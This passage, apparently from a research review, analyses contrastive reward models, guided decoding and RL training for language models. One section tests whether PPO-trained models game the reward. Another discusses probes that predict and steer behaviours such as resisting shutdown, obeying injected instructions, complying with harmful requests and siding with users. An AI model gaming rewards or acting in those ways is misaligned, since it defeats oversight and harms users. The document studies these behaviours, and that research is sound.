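Nath and colleagues may have used only one prototype. The main text describes a single set of 20 answers that score highly on all four qualities, but the appendix describes drawing 20 examples for each quality, which could mean four prototypes or one prototype made from 80 answers. The paper reports one win rate per quality, so even if each came from its own prototype, the results don't show how the complexity prototype affected correctness, or whether the helpfulness prototype would have raised complexity just as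 much.

Prototypes for different qualities might also turn out almost identical. In HelpSteer, helpfulness has a correlation of 0.85 with correctness and 0.63 with coherence, so the best answers on one of these qualities will often be among the best on the others. Complexity, whose correlation with helpfulness is only 0.24, would be the best candidate for testing separate control. And since the contrastive loss mainly separates good answers from bad ones, a prototype might steer towards good answers in general, whatever quality its examples had in common.

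### Missing comparisons

The experiment compares a fine-tuned model using one guide with an unmodified model using another. Running Llama 3 without a guide would show whether the prototype improves its answers and whether fine-tuning did any damage. Building a prototype from the same 20 answers with an ordinary reward model, and keeping everything else the same, would test the contrastive loss. A third comparison would guide the search with the contrastive model's ordinary score, which was nearly the same signal as goal similarity on mathematics solutions.

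*From Correctness to Utility* (2026) uses a design of this kind for mathematics problems. It runs four different evaluators through the same beam search with the same language models, so differences in the results come from the evaluator. It also gives the evaluators much more to choose from. Each stage has a budget of 4, 8, 20 or 100 candidates, each of which adds at most 256 tokens.

Another obvious baseline is best-of-n, in which the language model writes $n$ complete answers and the reward model picks one. Generating two candidates per chunk takes about as much compute as generating two complete answers, so best-of-2 would be a fair comparison if the search keeps one partial answer at a time. The two methods are the same when the answer fits into one chunk, as do the 31-word guided answer to the poem question and another of the printed answers, a one-sentence definition of a share of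 stock. In such cases the reward model compares finished answers, so guided decoding can only benefit from a forecast when the answer continues beyond the first chunk.

Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues compared their search with majority voting, a simpler method, using a similar amount of computation. With Llama 2 13B, the search solved 46.1% of GSM8K problems using 12,600 tokens, while majority voting solved 41.8% using 13,900. On commonsense questions, however, the search did worse than ordinary step-by-step answers that used similar computation. Choosing between partial answers may help more when a step can be clearly right or wrong, as in arithmetic, than when the question is open-ended, as many HelpSteer prompts are.

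### Guiding with scores for whole answers

A reward model can also guide generation without scoring unfinished answers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced one such method, energy-based decoding, in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*. They apply it to base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. A base model often continues a question with more text of the same kind instead of answering it.

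The method starts with four complete answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. It then divides this answer into 12 blocks, chooses a block boundary at random, keeps everything before it and has the language model rewrite the rest. The reward model scores the whole new answer. If the score is higher, the new answer replaces the old one. If it is lower, the new answer still has a chance of replacing it, with probability

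$$\exp\big(\beta\,[S(y') - S(y)]\big),$$

where $S(y)$ and $S(y')$ are the scores of the old and new answers, in standard deviations of the first four rewards, and $\beta$ is 3.5. A new answer that scores 0.2 lower replaces the old one about half the time, and one that scores 1.0 lower does so about 3% of the time. The procedure makes 12 such attempts. In the limit of many attempts, an answer would appear with a frequency proportional to

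$$p(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta S(y)\big),$$

where $p$ is the base model's own probability.

The rule for replacing an answer doesn't contain $p$, because the language model already proposes each ending in proportion to its probability. Prototype-guided decoding samples candidates from the language model and then multiplies by their probability again, so it favors probable text twice and the guide has less influence.

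In the main result, Qwen3-8B-Base's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, rose from 8.8 to 44.5. The other four base models also improved, though by very different amounts. Llama 3 8B rose only from 1.5 to 3.9. AlpacaEval uses a language model as judge, so it could share some of the biases described above, but Qwen3-8B-Base also improved on tests with objective answers. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 79.2% on 500 MATH problems and from 59.8% to 68.9% on a programming test.

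These gains can't be compared directly with the win rates for prototype-guided decoding. Base models have much more room to improve, because many of their outputs aren't answers. With guidance, the share of Llama 3 8B's outputs on the MATH problems that contained a final answer in the required form rose from 3.2% to 28.5%. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Nath and colleagues used, already follows instructions.

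Energy-based decoding is also slow. For open-ended questions, Qwen3-8B-Base took an average of 415 seconds per question instead of 21. Wang, Chen and colleagues compare it with ordinary generation and with Power Sampling, a search that uses no reward and favors text the model already assigns high probability. Power Sampling reached 29.2 on AlpacaEval with Qwen3-8B-Base, so the reward adds something beyond the search. But the main results include no best-of-n comparison. If a rewrite replaces half the answer on average, the procedure generates about as much text as ten complete answers, and choosing the best of ten might achieve part of the gain.

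An advantage of scoring whole answers is that the ranking loss trained the reward model to do exactly that. But every candidate must be finished before the reward model can score it. Prototype-guided decoding can reject a candidate after 52 tokens, as can value-guided decoding, which uses a forecast of the final score. Representations of unfinished answers would be useful here if they led to better answers than whole-answer scoring for the same amount of computation, but neither experiment makes that comparison.

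## Training a language model against the learned reward

Training a language model against a reward model avoids the extra computation that filtering and guided decoding need on every request. Nath and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems with both of their reward models, and the contrastive one led to slightly higher accuracy. The reward was the head's score for the complete solution, and they leave training with goal similarity to future work. Three Princeton researchers used a contrastive signal to reward intermediate steps in a number game, and their language models performed worse than without it.

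### From a score to a change in the weights

One round of PPO in the setup of Nath and colleagues works as follows.

1. The language model writes solutions to a batch of 512 problems.
2. The reward model reads each solution and gives it a score.
3. The program subtracts a penalty if the language model has drifted from its original version.
4. A value model, which learns during the same training, predicts the final result at every token. The *advantage* measures how much better or worse things turned out than predicted.
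5. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, with a limit on the change per round.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the value model reduces random variation in the updates, and the limit on each change keeps training stable. With $\pi$ for the current language model and $\pi_0$ for the original one, the penalised reward is

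$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Nath and colleagues start with $\beta = 0.02$. If every token of a 200-token solution has become 5% more probable, the log-probability ratio is about 9.8 and the penalty is about 0.2. Because they normalise the scores, the penalty is roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, a fairly weak restraint.

The language model was the tuned CodeLlama from the earlier experiments. It trained on 49,815 problems, of which 12,518 came from the GSM8K and MATH training sets and the rest from MathQA, another collection of word problems. One pass through the problems takes about 390 weight updates if the model writes one solution per problem. A small additional loss trained the model to imitate the correct solutions from the reward model's training data. These settings were the same for both reward models.

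### PPO and DPO on seven test sets

Nath and colleagues also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the dispreferred one. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four runs for each of the three trained models.

| Test set | Original model | DPO | PPO, ordinary reward model | PPO, contrastive reward model |
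|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 80.1 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| MATH | 43.6 | 44.8 | 43.4 | 45.1 |
| algebra222 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 65.8 | 70.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 60.1 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| Asdiv | 77.7 | 76.9 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| mawps | 93.5 | 90.3 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| svamp | 79.6 | 76.6 | 78.5 | 81.2 |

Nath and colleagues report a gain of 1.7 points over ordinary PPO, weighted by the size of the test sets, though the rounded figures in the table give slightly more. That gain is small, but ordinary PPO improved on the original model by only 0.2 points on average, counting each set equally, and made it worse on four of the seven sets. With the contrastive reward model, the average gain was 2.5 points, and scores fell on none of the sets. The original model's scores come from its developers, so small differences from them may reflect the testing procedure.

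DPO nearly matched contrastive PPO on GSM8K and MATH but did worse than the original model on all five of the less familiar sets. Nath and colleagues conclude that PPO with the contrastive reward model generalises better than DPO. On the less familiar sets, contrastive PPO beat DPO by an average of 3.9 points. Ordinary PPO also beat DPO on those sets, by an average of 1.2 points, so about 30% of the advantage was there without the contrastive loss.

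The 95% intervals for the two PPO methods don't overlap on any of the seven sets. But the four runs differ only in the randomness of PPO, such as the value model's starting weights and the order of the problems. The runs seem to have used only one reward model of each kind, so an unusually good or bad one would have affected all four runs.

The intervals may also understate the variation from PPO's own randomness. In a separate, longer run, the contrastively trained model reached 45.9% accuracy on MATH after one pass, outside the main experiment's interval of 45.0 to 45.2%. On algebra222, the gap between the two methods at that stage was 1.3 points, compared with 5.1 in the main experiment. With 222 problems, a gap of 5.1 points is only about 11 problems.

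### Why a better reward model helped so little

The contrastive loss raised the reward model's AUROC on MATH by 0.09, but accuracy on MATH after PPO rose by only 1.7 points. Nath and colleagues suggest that the gain in accuracy may have been small because the reward model learned from solutions written by Mixtral, not by the CodeLlama model being trained. They propose collecting new pairs from the current language model, retraining the reward model on them and repeating the process.

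This mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because it was already present when Nath and colleagues measured the contrastive model's large gain in AUROC. That model had learned from Mixtral's solutions but was tested on CodeLlama's. Retraining might still improve both reward models, or keep them accurate as PPO changes the way CodeLlama writes.

Some of the AUROC gain may not help PPO. AUROC can improve when scores become more comparable between problems, but the value model removes most of that improvement by subtracting the result it predicts for each problem. PPO needs a reward model that distinguishes good from bad solutions to the same problem.

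The contrastive model also put a correct solution first more often than the other reward model when both ranked CodeLlama's 50 solutions to each problem.

| | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, contrastive | MATH, ordinary | MATH, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one solution | 75.9% | 75.9% | 43.6% | 43.6% |
| Highest-scoring of 50 solutions | 80.8% | 84.6% | 43.8% | 51.7% |
| One solution after PPO | 79.3% | 80.5% | 43.4% | 45.1% |

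On MATH, choosing the best of 50 solutions by the ordinary score is hardly better than taking CodeLlama's single most probable solution, so PPO with this score unsurprisingly gained nothing. The contrastive score gains 8.1 points when it picks from 50 solutions, but PPO with it improved the language model by only 1.5 points. Much of the reward model's improvement therefore applied to CodeLlama's own solutions but was lost during PPO. A single pass with a low learning rate may be too little training. The longer run reached 46.5% accuracy on MATH, still far below 51.7%.

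*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) addresses the mismatch between the reward model and the language model without collecting new pairs. It feeds the language model's current hidden states into the reward model so that the scores can adjust as the language model changes. The paper proves that this lowers an upper bound on the reward model's error if the combined representation is well aligned, but reducing that bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error in practice.

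### Promising text without a good ending

A language model trained against a flawed reward model may learn to exploit its flaws. Contrastive training gives the language model one way to do this, because it teaches the reward model to give unfinished solutions high scores when they resemble good ones. In the bakery problem, a language model might learn to list the prices and quantities neatly, compute the cost of the doughnuts and then stop. The solution would look promising and might score well without giving the total.

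To check for such gaming, Nath and colleagues ran PPO with each reward model for five passes instead of one. They tracked average reward and solution length, and measured accuracy after each pass. With the contrastive reward model, accuracy rose from 80.2% after the first pass to 81.1% after the fifth on GSM8K, and from 45.9% to 46.5% on MATH. They describe training as fairly stable and conclude that the language model does not game the reward in practice.

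The accuracy figures are good evidence that the language model did not game the reward in the most obvious way, by omitting final answers. A solution without a final answer counts as wrong, so accuracy would have fallen if the model had learned to write many of them. Subtler changes, such as extra comments that raise the reward without changing the answer, would not show up in accuracy.

One run is also weak evidence of how often gaming happens. If gaming occurred in a third of runs, a single run would miss it two times out of three. Nath and colleagues think that the low learning rate prevented gaming by keeping the language model from changing much. If so, the run can't show what would happen with a higher learning rate, a weaker penalty or much longer training. Accuracy on MATH hardly changed after the second pass, so the last three passes may not have tested the reward model much harder.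 The result may not carry over to dialogue, where there is no correct answer to check. Nath and colleagues did not try PPO with the neural-network head, whose score is less closely tied to goal similarity.

Averaged over the seven test sets, accuracy after five passes of training with the ordinary reward model was 72.9%, the same as after one pass with the contrastive model. Five passes with the contrastive model raised it to 74.2%. In this one comparison, the contrastive model kept most of its lead with longer training, which was 1.6 points after the first pass and 1.3 after the fifth.

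### A contrastive critic for the Countdown game

A score for the whole answer gives every step the same credit, whether it helped or not. A *dense* reward scores individual steps, and goal similarity seems well suited to this. In *Augmenting Large Reasoning Models with Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, an unreviewed manuscript from Princeton, Shah, Wang and Yan tested a related idea on the number game Countdown. The player combines four given numbers by arithmetic to make a target. For example, 3, 5, 2 and 6 can make 8 as (6 − 2) × (5 − 3).

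The language models were trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is simpler than PPO and has no value model. For each problem, the language model writes a group of answers, and the advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if correct answers get a reward of 1 and others get 0, and two of eight answers are correct, the advantage is about 1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each of the others. A program checks the answers, so this basic version needs no reward model.

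The added contrastive critic was trained to match a point in a solution with that solution's goal, chosen from a batch whose other goals came from other solutions. Unlike the reward model of Nath and colleagues, it did not learn from pairs of good and bad answers.

The first critics Shah and colleagues tried were small language models that read the text of the solution. Models with 3 billion parameters were too slow, and smaller ones learned hardly anything useful. The researchers therefore built a network with fewer than a million parameters whose only inputs were the four starting numbers, the numbers left after some moves, and, as the goal, a set of numbers from later in the solution.

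This critic was fast and did well in its own training but made little difference to the language model. When Shah and colleagues plotted its representations of the goals, they found little more than a division into odd and even. The puzzles mostly need addition and subtraction, which don't change whether the numbers' total is odd or even. For example, the sum of 3, 5, 2 and 6 is even, and it stays even when any two of the numbers are replaced by their sum or difference. A critic that detects this pattern can rule out about half of the wrong goals in a batch without learning anything about good moves. The pattern doesn't help during the game, because the target can always be made from the starting numbers.

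The final critic used only the target as its goal, without the starting numbers, so it had to learn whether the numbers still available could make the target. It trained for 240,000 steps on solutions generated by a search program, and its loss fell steadily.

The language models did worse with the critic. After 1,500 steps, the success rate of Qwen 2.5 7B was about 70%, compared with 80% without the critic. For Llama 3.1 8B it was about 63% instead of 75%, although the critic had helped slightly in the first half of training. The manuscript's conclusion calls the method a proof of concept that can aid training, but both final results are evidence against this.

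Shah and colleagues replaced the learned critic with an exact one that searches all possible moves to determine whether the target can still be reached. With this critic, Qwen's success rate rose to about 90%. Feedback on individual steps can therefore help in this game, but the learned critic's feedback was not good enough. Shah and colleagues suspect the problem was noise. That would fit Llama's early improvement, because noisy feedback may help a weak model but hinder a stronger one.

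The exact critic shows only the best a learned critic could do, because it solves the puzzle by brute force, which is impossible for most problems people would want a language model to solve. The comparison also does not show that random noise was the cause. The cause could instead be systematic errors, which would be worse because the language model could learn to exploit them. Such errors could have come from the training data if the search program's solutions included abandoned attempts, since every dead end would then count as a step towards the target. Adding random mistakes to the exact critic until it was as inaccurate as the learned one would help separate these explanations. The manuscript gives no accuracy for the learned critic and appears to report one run per setting.

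The weight of the extra reward could also matter. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated the value of partial solutions by sampling continuations, then rewarded each segment for how much it changed that value. With a low weight, this reward changed accuracy by no more than 3 points in either direction. With a high weight, accuracy fell by 12.4 points, even though the updates still pointed in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of what would raise accuracy. A drop like the one in Countdown can therefore happen even with an accurate critic.

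### Dense rewards and similarity rewards since 2025

Step-by-step rewards can also require more computation than their benefit justifies. In their main experiments, Singh and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on MATH, and sampling four continuations at each of five positions used 91% of all generated tokens. After the same number of updates, the model trained with this reward scored 1.5 points higher than one trained with ordinary GRPO. With the same number of tokens, it scored 14.3 points lower, because ordinary GRPO could make 584 updates while the step-by-step method made only 50.

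They also tried a low-compute learned critic that predicts success from the language model's hidden states by linear regression. Like goal similarity, this critic is a simple readout of hidden states. With the same tokens, one version ended 0.7 points ahead of ordinary GRPO and the other made no clear difference. With the same training time, both ended slightly behind GRPO. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) reduces computation in a different way. It labels a step by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer relative to plausible wrong ones, which takes 98% fewer tokens than sampling continuations.

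A few later methods use similarity itself as a reward. In *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026), the language model continues a text, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the hidden states of its continuation and those of the real continuation. This goal is more specific than an average over thousands of good endings. But in one comparison on 12 long-text tasks, a reward for exactly matching the real continuation did slightly better, with an average score of 18.0 compared with 17.5.

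*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) measures how quickly and steadily a solution approaches its own final answer. Correct solutions tend to get close early, while incorrect ones fluctuate for longer, so the method can reward solutions without knowing the right answer. However, a solution that settles early on a wrong answer could also get a high reward. For reasoning about images, *CoLVR* (2026) supplements the usual reward for correct answers with a contrastive reward, which treats one correct attempt as the positive example and incorrect ones as negatives. Despite its title, *Latent-Space Contrastive Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Shan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward only on correctness and format, and uses its contrastive part to make the attempts more varied.

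Nath and colleagues propose using the reward model's representations directly in training. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) takes a closely related approach, using the reward model's hidden states to refine the advantages. *Planning without Search* (2025) trains a goal-conditioned value function on recorded attempts, including poor ones, and uses it to judge an agent's plans without a search.

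*Right Makes Might* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similarity loss to the language model itself during training. When several solutions to a problem are correct, the loss pulls together their last-layer representations at the token just before the final answer. For three sizes of Qwen3, average accuracy on eight mathematics tests was 3.8 to 6.2 points higher than with DAPO, a refined version of GRPO.

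Wang and colleagues tested alternatives to their loss, and the results are relevant to the contrastive objective. On four of the benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 41.7% with DAPO alone and 49.7% with the new loss added. Pushing correct and incorrect solutions apart instead gave 41.2%, and combining this with the new loss gave 42.3%. Wang and colleagues think pushing them apart is redundant because the ordinary reward already separates right from wrong. Pulling correct solutions together at the end of the text, where Nath and colleagues take their goal state, gave 41.0%.

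The gain seems fragile, though. Halving the weight of the loss lowered the result from 49.7% to 43.8%, and multiplying the weight by five lowered it to 40.4%. Wang and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each training run and only one result per setting, so the large gain, which appeared at only one weight and one position, needs to be replicated.

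## Whether the representations predict what comes next or recognise what is already written

In the bakery example, goal similarity falls when the solution multiplies 68 by 12. The representation may contain a forecast, because solutions that continue from that line usually end in the wrong total. Or it may only reflect the error in the line itself. Scale AI describes the score as a forecast, but the example fits both explanations, because a mistake already in the text also makes a wrong answer likely.

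The two explanations make different predictions when the quality of a text so far doesn't match how it is likely to end. In one of the problems that Nath and colleagues print, Lee runs the 400-metre hurdles in 38 seconds. He used to be two seconds faster than Gerald, whose speed has since improved by 10%. A solution that starts by putting Gerald's old time at 40 seconds contains no mistake so far. The next line might divide 40 by 1.1, which gives 36.4 seconds, or take 10% off 40, which gives 36, and at most one of these matches the answer key. If the language model usually chooses the wrong calculation, a score that predicts the outcome should already be low at "40", while a score that reflects only the errors already written should still be high.

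The reverse case is a solution with a mistake that the writer will probably notice and repair. A forecast of success should then stay fairly high, while a signal that recognises errors should fall.

Low similarity near the start may also reflect only the difficulty of the problem. Difficulty helps predict failure, but it is the same for every solution to a problem, so it can't help anyone choose between solutions.

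### Changing the points that training compares

Nath and colleagues trained several versions of the contrastive reward model that differ in which points in the answers the loss compares. The table shows the AUROC of the ordinary score on finished answers.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | Mean of the other five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking loss only | 0.805 | 0.618 | 0.797 |
| Standard contrastive loss | 0.852 | 0.708 | 0.835 |
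| Random goal states | 0.801 | 0.626 | 0.767 |
| Late goal states | 0.841 | 0.696 | 0.789 |
| Late starting points and goal states | 0.829 | 0.643 | 0.828 |

With random goal states, the gain disappears on GSM8K and almost disappears on MATH. On four of the other five sets, the AUROC is lower than with no contrastive loss, with the largest drop on Asdiv, from 0.829 to 0.723. The exception is svamp, where the AUROC rises from 0.761 to 0.802.

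The meaning of this result depends on how the goal states were chosen, which the paper's appendix leaves unclear. The appendix first describes drawing the negative goal state from any answer, even one to a different problem, but then attributes the result to random positive and negative goal states.

When only the negatives were random, the network had to distinguish the real continuation of an answer from unrelated text, which is close to the original task of Eysenbach and colleagues. This version depends more on a text's particular future than the standard one, but it brought no benefit. That suggests the standard method's gain comes from the contrast between good and bad answers, not from learning which text follows which. The result does not rule out a benefit from forecasting, because the network could have solved the task by matching topics, a shortcut like the odd and even totals in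 Countdown.

If the positives were random too, both kinds of pair came from the same pool and nothing distinguished them. For a pair with similarity $c$, the expected loss is then proportional to

$$-\log\sigma(c) - \log(1-\sigma(c)),$$

which is lowest at $c=0$. Training would push all representations towards being perpendicular, whatever the texts said. The experiment would then show only that an uninformative extra loss doesn't help, which is useful to know but has no bearing on forecasting.

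The two versions with late positions are more relevant. One took goal states only from the last tenth of each answer, but starting points from anywhere in it. The other took both from the last tenth. If the gain came from learning to forecast endings, the first version should work well, because the network always has to relate a point in the text to an ending. The second should lose most of the gain, because little is left to forecast by then.

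On GSM8K and MATH, the results lean towards forecasting. The version in which only the goal states are late keeps 77% of the gain on GSM8K and 87% on MATH. The version in which the starting points are also late, which leaves almost nothing to forecast, keeps 51% and 28%. The pattern reverses on the other five sets, where the version with almost nothing to forecast keeps about 82% of the average gain and the version with only late goal states keeps none. Each version is a single training run, so some of these differences may be noise, but the drop on MATH from 0.708 to 0.643 is too large to attribute to the choice of test problems.

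Even that drop could occur without forecasting. Mistakes happen throughout a solution. If the loss is never applied to the first nine tenths, it doesn't directly shape the representations of mistakes made there, and the network has less opportunity to learn what a wrong calculation looks like. Taking starting points from the whole answer would therefore also help a model that only recognises errors.

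A more basic limitation is that every figure in the table comes from finished answers, which leave nothing to predict. Scoring the first 20% or 40% of each answer with each version would be much more informative and would need no further training.

### The correlation between the two scores

Goal similarity and the ordinary score are strongly correlated on unfinished GSM8K solutions, even after only 20% of the text. The two scores share 97 to 98% of their variance (the squared correlation) with the linear head and 76 to 85% with a small neural network head.

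Nath and colleagues treat the overlap as a possible drawback. In creative writing, for example, a developer might want every unfinished story to get a low score, but one can score highly if it is likely to reach the goal. This explanation assumes that the similarity predicts how the story will continue, but an unfinished story could equally score highly because its sentences so far are good.

The correlation establishes that the contrastive loss and the head use nearly the same information early in a solution, although the ranking loss applies only at the last token. It can't show whether that information predicts what comes next, because two signals can agree perfectly whether both forecast, both recognise errors or both reflect the difficulty of the problem.

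The neural-network head could have provided a better test. With this head, the two scores no longer share 15 to 24% of their variation, so they should disagree on many partial solutions, and one could check which score is right more often about the finished answer. Separating the scores also lowers AUROC by only 0.02 on finished GSM8K answers.

### Labelling each sentence with the chance of a later behaviour

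A direct test of forecasting must measure how each text is likely to continue. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) measured this for four reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

The study covers six behaviours. Three appear in answers to multiple-choice questions: preferring a smaller immediate reward, seeking wealth and resisting shutdown. The other three appear in free-form answers: complying with a harmful request, obeying an instruction hidden in the data, and siding with a user whom most readers of an online forum judged to be in the wrong.

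For each prompt, the procedure was as follows.

1. Sample ten responses and split each into sentences.
2. Cut a response after its first sentence and let the model finish it at least ten times.
3. Record the share of the finished responses that show the behaviour.
4. Repeat this after every later sentence.

The resulting label estimates the value function, with the behaviour in place of a correct answer. Depending on the model and dataset, between 23% and 88% of prompts led to both outcomes across the ten responses, so the reasoning could still change the outcome for those prompts.

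Two responses can be equally good so far and still be likely to end differently. In one example, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model receives a harmful request. It complies in 70% of continuations when its first sentence begins "Okay, so I need to", and in 40% when it begins "Alright, so I need to". The model has not yet complied in either opening, so a signal that tracked this difference would have to be a forecast. The paper's appendix lists 30 completions per sentence for this model, which would make the gap about 2.5 standard errors. That would be fairly convincing for a pair chosen in advance, but it is weaker evidence for one picked out of many.

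Kortukov and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that leaves the model unchanged, to predict the labels from the model's internal vector in a middle layer at the end of each sentence. They used 100 prompts per dataset for training and 100 others for testing. Across the 24 combinations of model and behaviour, the probe correctly indicated whether the behaviour was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases, and its accuracy exceeded 70% in 20 of the combinations.

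The predicted probabilities were off by 20 to 30 percentage points on average for the multiple-choice behaviours and mostly by 10 to 20 for the others. Part of this error comes from the labels, because a label of 50% estimated from ten completions has a standard error of 16 points. Even a perfect forecast would often miss the label by that much.

A probe can do well on this test using only what is visible in the text. It might recognise the type of request, or a sentence in which the model says it will refuse. Kortukov and colleagues compare their probes with random guessing and with always predicting the dataset's average, and neither baseline rules this out. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) includes the missing kind of control. It compares classifiers given only the words with probes that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

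On XSTest, where alarming words appear in both classes, the probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best word-based classifier. On prompts by other authors, the probes' lead was between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes therefore used more than the words, though how much more varied greatly between test sets. It would be easy to add a word-based classifier to the behaviour experiment as the same control.

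### Detection features and prediction features

Kortukov and colleagues trained a second probe in the same way, but only on the final answers that follow the reasoning, where the behaviour is already present in the text. They call the signals this probe uses *detection features*, and the signals that predict a behaviour before it appears *prediction features*.

The second probe was clearly worse at predicting behaviour from the reasoning. The gap narrowed in the last third of the reasoning, and both probes performed about equally in the final answer. A probe trained on finished responses is therefore unreliable for predicting early on how a response will turn out.

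Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent past and future behaviour differently. That is plausible, but the experiment has a confound. Reasoning and final answers differ in wording and purpose, so a probe trained on one may do badly on the other even if the model represents past and future behaviour the same way. A cleaner comparison would train both probes on sentences from the reasoning, one to detect whether the text so far already expresses the behaviour and the other to predict whether the behaviour will follow.

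The first probe may also succeed partly by detecting decisions the model has already stated, since its training data include sentences that state them. Dropping everything after the first such statement would show how well the probe predicts a decision before the model states it. Such prediction does seem possible in some cases. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) cites a study in which probes recovered a reasoning model's final answer well before it appeared in the text.

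Representations may not predict what comes next in every kind of text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes linear probes that predict the token several positions ahead, and concludes that the information they need is specific to certain tasks and absent from general text. In rhyming verse, one probe predicts the rhyme word from the line break, before the line is written. But an exact token is much harder to predict than success or failure, so success or failure could still be predictable in general text.

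### Choosing sentences by predicted behaviour

Kortukov and colleagues also use the probes to steer generation, in a method called Future Probe Controlled Generation (FPCG). The language model writes ten candidates for the next sentence and processes each one. A probe then estimates how likely the behaviour is after each candidate, and the program keeps the candidate with the highest or lowest estimate. These steps repeat until the response is complete. The probe used for steering is a small neural network, which was slightly more accurate than the linear probe.

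The table shows how often each behaviour occurred in the DeepSeek model's responses.

| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring the immediate reward | 5.1% | 46.2% | 88.9% |
| Seeking wealth | 15.1% | 43.1% | 81.2% |
| Resisting shutdown | 22.6% | 47.0% | 78.1% |
| Complying with harmful requests | 29.0% | 70.2% | 89.5% |
| Obeying injected instructions | 28.2% | 61.6% | 82.1% |
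| Siding with the user | 13.8% | 69.7% | 93.9% |

The effects were smaller in the other three models but always in the intended direction. The smallest was a reduction in wealth-seeking from 7.7% to 6.3% in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Even choosing between two candidates could change behaviour considerably. Nath and colleagues also used two candidates in their guided decoding but sampled at a temperature of 0.2, compared with 1.0 here, so their candidates probably differed much less.

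FPCG damaged the outputs very little by the two measures in the paper. The share of responses without a usable answer was at most 3% in 45 of the 48 steered settings, and 8%, 15% and 18% in the other three. The second measure was perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. In the DeepSeek model, FPCG raised perplexity in one of 12 settings. Activation steering, the usual method, adds a fixed vector to the model's representations at every token, and it raised perplexity in nine.

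FPCG's output should have low perplexity whatever score is used to choose the sentences, because every sentence is an ordinary sample from the model. Neither measure shows whether the reasoning is sound or the answer useful. Ten well-formed sentences in a row, each chosen for where it leads, could still make a poor argument.

Whether FPCG or activation steering was stronger depended on the model and the behaviour. In the DeepSeek model, with activation steering kept mild enough to spoil fewer than 10% of responses, FPCG was stronger on three behaviours, similar on one and slightly weaker on two. In the largest model, QwQ-32B, activation steering was usually stronger. In gpt-oss-20b, activation steering was stronger on three behaviours but ruined almost every response on the other three, where FPCG still worked.

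The paper's title attributes the improvement to predicting future behaviour, but the two methods also differ in how they steer the model. Activation steering changes the model's internal vectors using detection features, while FPCG selects among finished sentences using prediction features. Kortukov and colleagues report no run in which the detection probe selects the sentences, so FPCG's advantage in output quality might come entirely from selection. Running FPCG once with each probe would show how much prediction contributes.

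### What this means for an average of finished answers

Nath and colleagues build their goal state from the last tokens of finished answers, the same part of the text that a detection probe is trained on. They then compare this goal state with unfinished text. The results of Kortukov and colleagues suggest that this comparison should work badly early in a response.

The contrastive loss could change that. It pulls the representations at early points of a good answer towards those at later points, so a direction that marks good endings might also come to mark promising beginnings. The language models that Kortukov and colleagues studied had no such training. To check, one could build a goal state from an ordinary reward model's representations and run the same filter. If it worked much worse than the contrastive version on the first third of a solution, but about equally well at the end, the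 contrastive loss would have turned a detection feature into something more like a prediction feature.

A probe on the model that writes the response can pick up that model's own tendencies, such as a habit of refusing after a certain phrase. A reward model reads text written by another model, so it can forecast only what writers like those in its training data tend to do next. In the mathematics experiments, that writer is Mixtral. An error such as 68 × 12 is wrong whichever model wrote it, so a reward model that recognised errors would be less affected by a change of writer.

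The labels also differ. Kortukov and colleagues measured many continuations of each text, while a preference pair records how one answer turned out. A contrastive reward model must generalise across similar texts to learn probabilities from single outcomes, and it is unclear whether 257,584 pairs are enough.

### A value axis in a language model

Some language models may contain a signal like goal similarity without contrastive training. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B's representations that indicates whether the model's current approach will succeed.

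Jiang and colleagues constructed the vector from 300 conversations invented by another language model. In each, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after every attempt. The researchers took the first paragraph written after the player had worked out the rule. They averaged the representations after the point where the text satisfies the rule and subtracted the average from before it. In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", they would subtract the average for the words before the dash from the average for the words after it.

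By that stage the player has already named the right rule, so success is almost certain before the dash, and the expected reward hardly changes there. But the text now satisfies the rule, which makes the axis look more like a detection feature than its name suggests.

Its behaviour on other tasks is less clear. Jiang and colleagues gave the model 455 questions from the AIME mathematics competition and asked whether it thought each of its answers was correct. The position on the axis just before the reply separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUROC above 0.75. This AUROC measures agreement with the model's stated confidence, not with whether the answer was correct. The value on the axis also dropped shortly before the model changed course with a word such as "Wait". The drop anticipates the next words, but it may simply reflect a mistake the model had already made.

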